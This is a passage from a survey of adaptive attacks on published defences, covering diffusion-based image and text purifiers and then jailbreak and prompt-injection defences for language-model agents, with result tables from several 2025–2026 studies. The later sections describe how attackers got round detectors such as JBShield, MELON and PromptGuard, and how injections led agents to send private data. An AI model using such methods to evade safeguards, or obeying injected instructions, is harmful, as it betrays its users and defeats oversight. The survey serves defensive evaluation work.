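A long chain of steps can also make the gradient too small or too large to use. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step ends at less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step ends at nearly 14,000 times its original size. DiffPure adds to the difficulty by drawing new random noise at the start and again at every denoising step.

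Attackers had usually avoided this by using BPDA, which treats the denoiser's derivative as 1. This approximation works when the defence barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression barely change clean images, while diffusion purifiers change their structure. The approximation is therefore wrong for diffusion purifiers. Under BPDA with averaging, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which made it look even stronger than it did under AutoAttack.

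Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to compute the gradient without storing every intermediate step. The method treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, which recovers the intermediate images and the gradient together. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations only approximately, so the recovered images can differ from those the defence produced.

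### Three attempts at a better gradient

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker computes the gradient through a version of the denoiser with fewer steps, which fits in memory, and uses that gradient to attack the full version. The gradient is approximate, but the shorter version uses the same network and behaves much like the full one.

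Lee and Kim ran PGD with averaging over the noise and changed only the source of the gradient. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.8% with the surrogate. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD even with the surrogate, leaving 63.6% accuracy. GDMP, a guided version of DiffPure originally tested with BPDA, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Lee and Kim recommend computing the gradient through the whole defence where memory allows, using the surrogate otherwise, and preferring PGD with averaging to AutoAttack.

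Kang and colleagues found a way to fit the whole defence in memory. Their method works in segments:

1. Run the full purification and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, recompute it from the stored image before it, and find the gradient across that one step.
3. Discard the internal values and do the same for the step before, multiplying the gradients together along the way.

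A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 stored images take up little more than a megabyte. The attacker runs each step twice but holds only one step's internal values in memory at a time. Kang and colleagues used the method on chains of up to 1,000 steps.

They also changed the objective. Let xₜ be the image at noise level t while the defence is adding noise, and x′ₜ the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The two should be similar if denoising works well. DiffAttack searches for an altered image that maximises

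classification loss + λ · average over t of [ w(t) · distance(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

where w(t) and λ are weights. The second term rewards the attacker for making the denoiser drift off course at intermediate steps, where the gradient has a shorter path to travel. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.9%.

All nine accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for DiffPure under DiffAttack are multiples of 1/64, so they may have used as few as 64 images. The standard error would then be about six percentage points. The largest drops in accuracy they report, of more than 20 points, are much larger than that.

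In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) dropped the extra objective and used more computing power instead. They ran PGD for 200 steps with exact gradients, averaged over 20 draws at each step. That takes 4,000 complete purifications per image, or about 400,000 calls to the diffusion network, not counting the backward passes. DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy under this attack. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.6%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.2%, so more computing of the same kind did not help.

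Three different methods had now put DiffPure's accuracy at about 46%, nearly 20 points below the adversarially trained model it was supposed to have beaten. Adversarial training still protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, but the evidence for DiffPure's advantage against other kinds relied partly on the same adjoint gradient.

### One purification or many

All these tests purified each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the same image and get new noise each time. Suppose the defence mislabels an image in 10% of purifications. It has a 90% chance of labelling the image correctly once, but only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. A majority vote over ten purifications would almost always label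 it correctly.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured DiffPure all three ways after fixing mistakes in earlier gradient code. In one common setup, rounding in a software library made the backward pass call the diffusion network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code averaged over too few draws. They then ran AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.1% with one purification, 39.5% with a majority vote over ten, and 17.2% when a single error in ten counted as a success for the attacker.

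The first of these figures is no lower than the roughly 46% that three groups had already reached. Kassis and colleagues describe it as a large improvement on another team's 62.1%. Their attack used only 10 steps instead of 200, though, so the corrected gradient seems to be more efficient. The much lower 17.2% comes from a 100-step attack and a different way of counting.

The right count depends on what the attacker can do. A spammer can send the same message thousands of times and needs only some copies to get through, while someone trying to fool a face recognition system may be locked out after a few attempts. The test behind the 17.2% is also harsher than "one error in ten" suggests. The attack checks ten purifications after each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so an image can have as many as 1,000 chances to be misclassified. An attacker who finds an error by chance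 on a private copy of the model still needs it to happen again on the real system. The majority vote is a better measure of whether the attacker has found an image that reliably fools the defence.

*DiffBreak* also casts doubt on some of the more elaborate attacks. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack's extra objective made no difference to DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it left accuracy 9.4 points higher than the plain attack did. DiffAttack's original success therefore probably came more from its segment-wise gradients than from its extra objective. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to attack, because Wang and colleagues found that averaging gradients over all of them could mislead the search, but this lowered majority-vote accuracy by only three images out of 256.

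Kassis and colleagues explain these results with a theorem that a gradient attack takes control of the diffusion model. They describe the model's parameters as adversarially aligned, but the parameters don't change during an attack. Their argument supports the simpler point that the diffusion model is itself a neural network and responds to its input in ways an attacker can exploit. Its output isn't guaranteed to look like a clean image of the right class.

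### A change that survives the noise

The same team then built an attack that changes groups of neighbouring pixels together. DiffPure's noise is independent from one pixel to the next, so it partly cancels out when averaged over an area. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 for one pixel, its average over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.032. A shift of 0.063 shared by the whole patch is about twice that, so it would still stand out from the noise.

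The attack passes the image through a series of smoothing filters and learns a different filter for each pixel. It limits the image's LPIPS score, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, rather than the change to each pixel. The attack cut DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. With an adversarially trained classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was still only 0.8%.

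The table lists the results for DiffPure. The ImageNet rows all use the same classifier, and the CIFAR-10 rows use two sizes of one architecture.

| Test | Dataset | Limit on the change | Attack and how success was counted | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | BPDA with averaging | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 70.6% |
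| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | PGD, surrogate gradient | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | DiffAttack | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | PGD, full gradient, 200 steps | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, corrected gradient, one purification | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | The same, majority of ten | 39.5% |
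| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | The same, any error in ten | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | LPIPS of 0.05 | Smoothing filters, majority of 128 | 3.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 44.4% |
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | DiffAttack | 31.3% |
| Kassis and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, corrected gradient, majority of eight | 29.7% |
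| Kassis and colleagues | ImageNet | LPIPS of 0.05 | Smoothing filters, majority of eight | 0.0% |

The rows with an LPIPS limit cannot be compared with the others, because the attacker could make changes that the per-pixel limits rule out. These rows show that DiffPure is weak against a kind of change that people barely notice. This matters because the DiffPure paper had presented the method as a defence against unforeseen attacks.

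### How much the randomness contributed

Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Its accuracy under their attack was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the normal version, and they suggested that randomness had made the defence stronger. Two years later, in the ADBM paper, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using an attack with full gradients. Accuracy was 41.2% without fresh noise and 45.8% for the normal version.

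The two attacks give nearly the same result on the less random version but differ by 25 points on the normal one. The experiments differ in detail, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But the simplest explanation is that the adjoint attack worked reasonably well until the noise interfered with it. Most of the 31 points that randomness seemed to add disappeared when the attacker had better gradients.

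*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by giving the attacker the exact random draws. It argues that diffusion purifiers avoid attacks mostly through randomness and have little ability to remove the attacker's change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes, and likewise reports that they rarely restore the original image and more often smooth a change into a consistent shift in one direction.

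Some researchers try to increase randomness. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied the share of noise that the denoiser replaces with new noise at each step. Accuracy under PGD with averaging rose steadily as that share went from none to all, so their defence, DiffAP, replaces all of it. We can't tell from this experiment whether the defence became more robust or the attacker's search only became harder. The number of draws an attacker must average grows with the square of the noise, so a fixed number of draws gives a worse gradient as the noise increases, even if the model's errors stay the same.

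### Denoisers that seem to have held up

A few newer denoisers have better results than DiffPure. ADBM trains the diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's. The gain is modest, but they measured it with the same strong attack that had revealed DiffPure's weakness.

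DiffAP reports a lead of more than 20 points over earlier methods. Besides its extra noise, it uses guidance, pulling the picture back towards the original input during denoising. This gives the input a second route to the output, which the attacker's gradient has to include. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attack code had left this route out. When they added it to an attack on MimicDiffusion, which relies on guidance alone, accuracy fell from a reported 92.7% to 25.8% under a majority vote. DiffAP's figures need to be checked with an attack that also includes this route.

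*TARO* (2026) reports that the smoothing-filter attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% accuracy, while the paper's new purifier kept substantially more. The test averaged over 20 draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on the same dataset. *TARO* also reports that images built to beat the DiffPure version did not beat the new purifier, but that is a static test. The favourable results for ADBM, DiffAP and TARO come from the teams that proposed them, so outside researchers still need to try to break these defences.

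### Denoisers that rewrite text

Text purifiers apply the same idea to words. In 2023, Li and co-authors published a defence that hides some of the words in a text and has a masked language model, such as BERT, fill the gaps. The classifier then labels the new text. Hiding words corresponds to adding noise in DiffPure, and the language model corresponds to the diffusion model, except that it fills the gaps in one step instead of many.

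In the altered review "A slow start, but a stirring and cunning film", the attacker has changed two of the nine words. If the defence hides three words at random, it has a 58% chance of hiding at least one of those two but only an 8% chance of hiding both. If it hides only "cunning", the language model picks a replacement based on the rest of the sentence, which still contains "stirring". Repeating the process with other random choices and combining the results gives each altered word several chances to be replaced.

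According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, this defence raised accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug on news items and several sets of reviews. They also say that MaskPure, by Gietz and Kalita, matched or outperformed other defences of its time and needs no adversarial training.

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug do not account for the denoiser's rewriting of the text. An adaptive attacker would look for words that either fool the classifier when they stay in the text or lead the language model to fill a nearby gap with something misleading. These static attacks would find the second kind only by accident.

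### How gradient attacks handle words

To search for such words with gradients, an attacker can use TextGrad's continuous weights on the candidate substitutes. The classifier receives a blend of the candidates' vectors. If "smart", "ingenious" and "cunning" have vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, the blend is

u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The rate at which the loss L changes with each weight is then an ordinary derivative:

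∂L/∂wᵢ = vᵢ · ∇ᵤL

Suppose these rates are 0.2, 0.1 and, for "cunning", 0.9. The attacker moves weight from the first two words to "cunning" and computes the rates again. TextGrad uses further weights to decide which positions in the text to change, so it searches for positions and substitute words at the same time.

T-PGD adds a small change directly to the vectors of the whole text, following the gradient as PGD does for images, and then uses a language model's word predictor to turn the result back into words. This allows a wider range of rewrites, but the predictor may choose words that alter the meaning, so the attacker has to filter the results.

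Both methods can lose their advantage when they turn the result back into words. A blend of half "smart" and half "cunning" might fool the classifier even though neither word does alone. Attackers therefore sample several texts from the final weights and test each one on the real model. They can use a similar blend to pass a gradient through mask-and-fill defences. The language model fills in real words in the forward pass, and in the backward pass the attacker treats each choice as a blend of the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. This is BPDA with a closer approximation than the identity.

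### What a test of DiffuseDef would need

The image results suggest how to test DiffuseDef properly, although nobody has yet shown that the same methods work on text. DiffuseDef denoises the hidden state, not the words, so the attacker doesn't face a language model that rewrites the text, and the word substitutions are the only discrete part of the attack.

The gradient should pass through the encoder, all five denoising steps, the average of the ten copies and the classifier layer. This is much easier than it was for DiffPure because DiffuseDef's denoiser is a single transformer layer, so an exact gradient should fit in memory without the adjoint method or a surrogate. The tester should still check the code by making a tiny change to the word vectors, with the random draws held fixed, and comparing the change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. This check would probably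 have revealed the errors Kassis and colleagues found in earlier code.

Each step of the search should average over several draws of the noise. Twenty draws, the number used in the ADBM paper, would need about as much computing as 100 runs of plain BERT, since the encoder runs only once. Allowing for backward passes, an attack of 200 steps would need roughly eleven times as much computing as the average TextFooler attack on DiffuseDef, which a university team could manage. The tester should then double the number of draws and the number of steps separately to see whether accuracy keeps falling.

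The attack must produce real text that stays within the benchmark's limits on similarity and number of changed words. People should read a sample, because automatic similarity scores miss many changes of meaning. The tester should also classify each finished text many times with new noise and report how often it is misclassified, since a single error may be due to chance.

The tester should also run simpler attacks alongside the gradient search. One is TextFooler with scores averaged over repeated queries. Another tests the full defence on texts that fool the base model. For single-word changes, the tester can try every possibility, because an AG News item has about 43 words and 50 candidates for each give only 2,150 altered texts. If any of these fools DiffuseDef and the gradient search misses it, the search is at fault. When calculating the final accuracy, the tester should count a text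 as safe only if every attack on it failed.

### Why the image results may not carry over

A large drop in DiffuseDef's accuracy is plausible because it shares some features with DiffPure. Both add noise and remove it in steps, and both have done well mainly against attacks that don't account for this. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure kept more than 80% accuracy against two black-box attacks, about 36 points more than it kept under DiffAttack. DiffuseDef's best-known results, such as its 84.5% on AG News, also come from tests against black-box attacks.

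But DiffuseDef has less noise relative to the attacker's changes. DiffPure's noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change to a pixel, whereas the noise in DiffuseDef's averaged hidden state is at most about as large as the change an attack typically makes there. If noise was the main reason for DiffPure's early success, it may explain less of DiffuseDef's. DiffuseDef also averages ten copies before classification, which works somewhat like a majority vote, so an attacker would probably gain less by resubmitting the same input than they would against DiffPure.

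The two defences also protect different kinds of model. DiffPure protects an ordinary image classifier with almost no robustness, whereas DiffuseDef usually sits on an adversarially trained model, which on its own kept more than half its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. An attack that cancelled the denoiser's effect might therefore leave accuracy at about that level instead of near zero, though a stronger attack could also lower the base model's accuracy.

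Finally, gradients may be a poorer guide for text, because replacing a word is a discrete change and the gradient at the old word may be a poor predictor of the new word's effect. RSMI's results under T-PGD already suggest this. If a gradient attack on DiffuseDef failed, the tester would still have to find out whether the defence had stopped it or whether the attack method works poorly on text. Running the same attack on the base model without the denoiser would help to distinguish these explanations.

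## Published defences for large language models under adaptive attack

Unlike a text classifier, a large language model can write anything, and as an agent it can also use tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content its developer has tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Since 2025, several teams have run adaptive attacks on published defences against both. Most defences did badly, but a few newer designs have done better so far.

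### Success is harder to define

The 2021 benchmark for text classifiers capped the share of words an attacker could change. Attacks on language models have no such limit, because the attacker has no original text whose meaning must be kept. This makes it hard to tell whether two teams gave their attackers equal freedom.

Researchers often score a jailbreak by having another language model judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with such judges. Some count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge. Finally, the defence may resemble the judge. If a defence ran the same judge on every answer and blocked whatever it flagged, it would get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge missed. A model that refuses every request would get a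 perfect score too, so testers also need to measure how much useful work the defended model can still do.

Prompt injections against agents are easier to score, because the tester can check whether the agent did what the injection asked, such as sending an email. But the tester still has to decide how many tries the attacker gets, and whether an attack counts as a success if the agent fails to finish the user's own task.

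### The twelve defences of 2025

The largest adaptive test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations released in October 2025. They included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break the image defences of 2018 and 2020. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, published the paper in 2026.

The team chose twelve recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

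- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction found by automatic search.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
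- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different, harmless task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

The attacks fall into four classes. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, tests it and uses the result to improve the next one. Gradient attacks work as they do on classifiers, but the team found them unreliable on language models and used them only on RPO. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding successful attempts. In the search attack, a language model revises a pool of earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth class, people write the attacks. For each defence, the team picked the class or classes that seemed most likely to work.

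The table compares weaker tests with the automated adaptive attacks. The first eight rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. In these rows, the weaker test is the benchmark's fixed attack, which the team ran itself. In the last three rows, the weaker test's result comes from the defence's own paper.

| Defence | Attack success in the weaker test | Attack success under adaptive attack |
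|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Near zero | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |

The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, also failed, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%. The Data Sentinel paper had already tested its defence against adaptive attacks and found almost none that got through. Like *The Odds are Odd*, it had adapted its attacks but missed the ones that worked.

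Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the fixed attack. The lowest fixed-attack success rate that *The Attacker Moves Second* mentions for prompt defences, 1%, comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which had a rate of only 5% on its own. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A near-zero score on an old benchmark may therefore mean only that newer models have learned to resist the attacks in it.

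The results for GPT-5 Mini are also less one-sided. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Spotlighting seems to have helped here, although the team concludes that prompt defences add no robustness. The evidence that it helped is weak, because results varied a lot between runs and the team ran only one search per case. The team expects a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini.

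PIGuard was the most resistant defence in the table, but it also blocked a lot of ordinary work. Gemini completed 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. A detector that flags so much harmless material will stop some attacks simply because it flags so often.

### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections one at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

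The team could compare people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That reduction matters if an attacker has few chances or risks being caught. But these rates also depend on how people played. With PromptGuard, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, although a detector can hardly make a model easier to attack. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to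 keep submitting shorter versions.

The team also used two definitions of success. In the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out both the injected task and the user's own. For the main results, including the 29 out of 29, the injected task was enough. Under the stricter rule, a few combinations of model and defence had success rates that round to zero.

### How much tailoring adds

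An adaptive attack may do better than a static one because the attacker knows the defence or simply because the attack is stronger. Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment that helps to separate these two explanations.

"Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents" tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 cases. The defences included detectors, added warnings, paraphrasing of the incoming text and training on failed attacks. The attackers had access to the parameters of both the agent and the defence, and used gradients to find text to add to the injected instructions. The attack success rate was above 50% against every defence.

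For Llama3-8B, the plain injections had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence. Much of the increase must therefore come from the gradient search, which would also have made the attack stronger against an undefended agent. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues compared text optimised without regard to the defence with text optimised against it:

| Defence | Agent | Success of untailored attack | Success of tailored attack |
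|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unnatural text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting unnatural text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Tailoring the attack to the defence made a large difference in all four cases. It matters most when a defence targets a side effect of the usual attack, such as gibberish, because an attacker who knows this can avoid producing it. A trained detector had the same problem, catching 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the tailored ones against Vicuna-7B and 10% against Llama3-8B.

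The attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to take two steps. On average, 87% to 90% succeeded when a single harmful action was enough, compared with 57% to 68% when the agent had to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues optimised their text only for the first step, so a better attack might close this gap. They did not test combinations of defences or measure how much each defence interfered with normal use.

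### JBShield and its repair

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that looks at the model's internal representation of a prompt. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. The JBShield paper reported that an attack adapted to these scores never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. It did not describe that attack in detail, and the attack's code was not public when Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own adaptive attack in *Revisiting JBShield*.

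JBShield raises an alarm only when its harmful-content score and its jailbreak score are both high. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse got past JBShield and produced harmful answers at most 6% of the time. An attack that targeted the harmful-content score did so 50% of the time, and one that combined both aims did so 53.4% of the time. The combined attack avoided detection by keeping the harmful-content score low, even though the jailbreak score stayed high.

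These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate. When all 100 requests in each test are counted, the combined attack has no advantage over the detector-only attack, since both succeeded on 47. The finding that JBShield fails holds either way. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated the detector with different amounts of data, the combined attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. With JBShield's second part included, which adjusts the model's internal state to make it refuse, the success rate in the original setting was 30.7%.

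Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing at three layers and five positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones, which the model would usually refuse anyway. RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield.

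That was a static test, so the pair also designed attacks against RTV with full knowledge of it. The best one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. Most searches reached the 600-step limit, but the successful ones averaged only 181 steps, which suggests that longer searches of the same kind would add little.

RTV did worst against PAIR, an older attack that uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. It caught 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar do not report how many of the missed prompts led to harmful answers, but an attacker who knew about RTV would probably start with fluent text. The 7% therefore measures only one kind of attack and may be well below RTV's worst case. All the tests used a single model, and nobody outside the team has reported an attempt to break RTV.

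### Defences outside the model

Another approach assumes that an injection will sometimes fool the model and limits what the agent can then do. A separate program checks each tool call against a set of rules and blocks any that break them. The program doesn't interpret language, so no wording can make it allow a forbidden call. In that respect the defence is closer to a certificate than to a detector, but it protects only against actions that the rules forbid.

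*The Attacker Moves Second* left out some defences of this kind, including CaMeL, which makes the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material. The team explained that injections would inevitably fail in most of its scenarios because they arrive too late to change the plan, and that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. All twelve defences it tested failed, but the selection omitted some of the hardest targets.

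*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applied its own protocol to Progent, one defence that operates outside the model. Progent's rules are strict, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent works. The adaptive attack was meant to make the rule-writing model permit the harmful action. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

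| Type of task | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, because the attack failed there even without it. On the chat tasks, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. The study suggests that disguising the injection from the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better on each type of task, which would raise the average success rate from 2.6% to 4.8%.

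That rate is still far below the rates for detectors, but the evidence is thin. The agent was a weak model with 7 billion parameters, and the study tried only one handmade attack and no automated search. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds products on this approach. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

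Rules on actions also can't stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary, and they work poorly when the untrusted text is supposed to decide the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar.

### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives the attacker up to fifteen attempts, whereas many benchmarks allow only one. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another, for example to extract a password or get a bad paper accepted. After each failure, the attacker sees the defender's response and tries again, while the defender starts afresh. The 945 contests used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender.

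| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference has slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. In both versions, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures. The success rate was still rising at round 15.

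The gap is this large partly because the team had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. Other tests show a similar pattern, though. The Progent study quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and repetition alone does not defeat them quickly.

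Learning from failure seems to help attackers more than repetition does. In a separate test with three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those with the same number of attempts but no record of them won none. Jain and colleagues also found that giving the defender a memory of the conversation reduced attack success from 57% to 31%.

One simple defence is a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. In a test across six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26% with this defence. In two scenarios where attackers had claimed false authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. In the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45, so an average over scenarios can hide that a defence has no effect on one kind of attack.

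### What the attackers knew

These results come from researchers who were looking for each defence's worst case, and most of them had far more information than an ordinary attacker. They also measured success differently from one another, so ranking the defences by their percentages would be a mistake. But a few of the experiments give some idea of how much an attacker gains from reading about a defence.

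MELON is the clearest case. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it let through 76% of attacks from a search given no information about how it worked. Giving the search the paper and the implementation raised this to 95%, so publication helped the attacker, but most attacks succeeded without it.

Model Armor is proprietary, yet with Gemini 2.5 Pro it failed about as often as two of the three detectors whose models are public. The competitors also succeeded without being told which defence they faced. Keeping the design secret did not protect these systems from attackers who could keep testing them. This access may have mattered more than the published papers, since it included two things many real services do not reveal: each detector's confidence score, which the search attack could see, and the agent's reasoning, which the competitors could read.

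Zhan and colleagues' results suggest a larger benefit from knowing the defence, but their attackers used the parameters of the agent and the detector as well as a description of the defence. Someone who has only read a paper could not run the same attack unless the models were public or a close substitute worked.

Most attackers would have had the resources to run the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*. When it succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The reinforcement learning attacks and the competition took far more resources.

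Attacks that work on one model do not always work on others. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% of trials on the other two models. The success rate on a different model ranged from 5% for sequences that had beaten Gemini and were replayed on GPT-5.4 to 72% for the reverse. A published collection of attack texts may therefore be much less useful to an attacker than the ability to test new attacks on the target.

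## Whether publishing a defence raises the risk of attack

Li and colleagues warned that someone might design an attack specifically for DiffuseDef. For that to count as a reason against publishing a defence, four things have to be true:

1. Publication tells attackers how the defence works.
2. That knowledge makes attacks cheaper or stronger.
3. Someone uses the knowledge against a system that relies on the defence.
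4. The harm is greater than what defenders gain from publication.

Each claim involves a comparison with what would have happened without the paper. Suppose an attacker's chance of beating a system is q₀ if the defence is unpublished and q₁ after publication. Publication accounts only for the difference, q₁ − q₀. In the tests of MELON, for example, the paper and the code added 19 percentage points to the attack success rate.

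### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on a secret design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a military cipher. The first, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must be "practically, if not mathematically, indecipherable". The second is that it must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "The enemy knows the system."

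Kerckhoffs was thinking about how armies use ciphers in practice. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that designs leak through mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering. An army can replace a leaked key the same day, but if a secret design leaks, it has to invent another cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. It therefore makes sense for a cipher's security to depend only on keeping the key secret.

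Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy will learn how their system works. The principle doesn't require them to publish the design, so an army can follow it and still keep a good cipher secret. It therefore supports testing a defence against informed attackers, but it doesn't show that publication is harmless.

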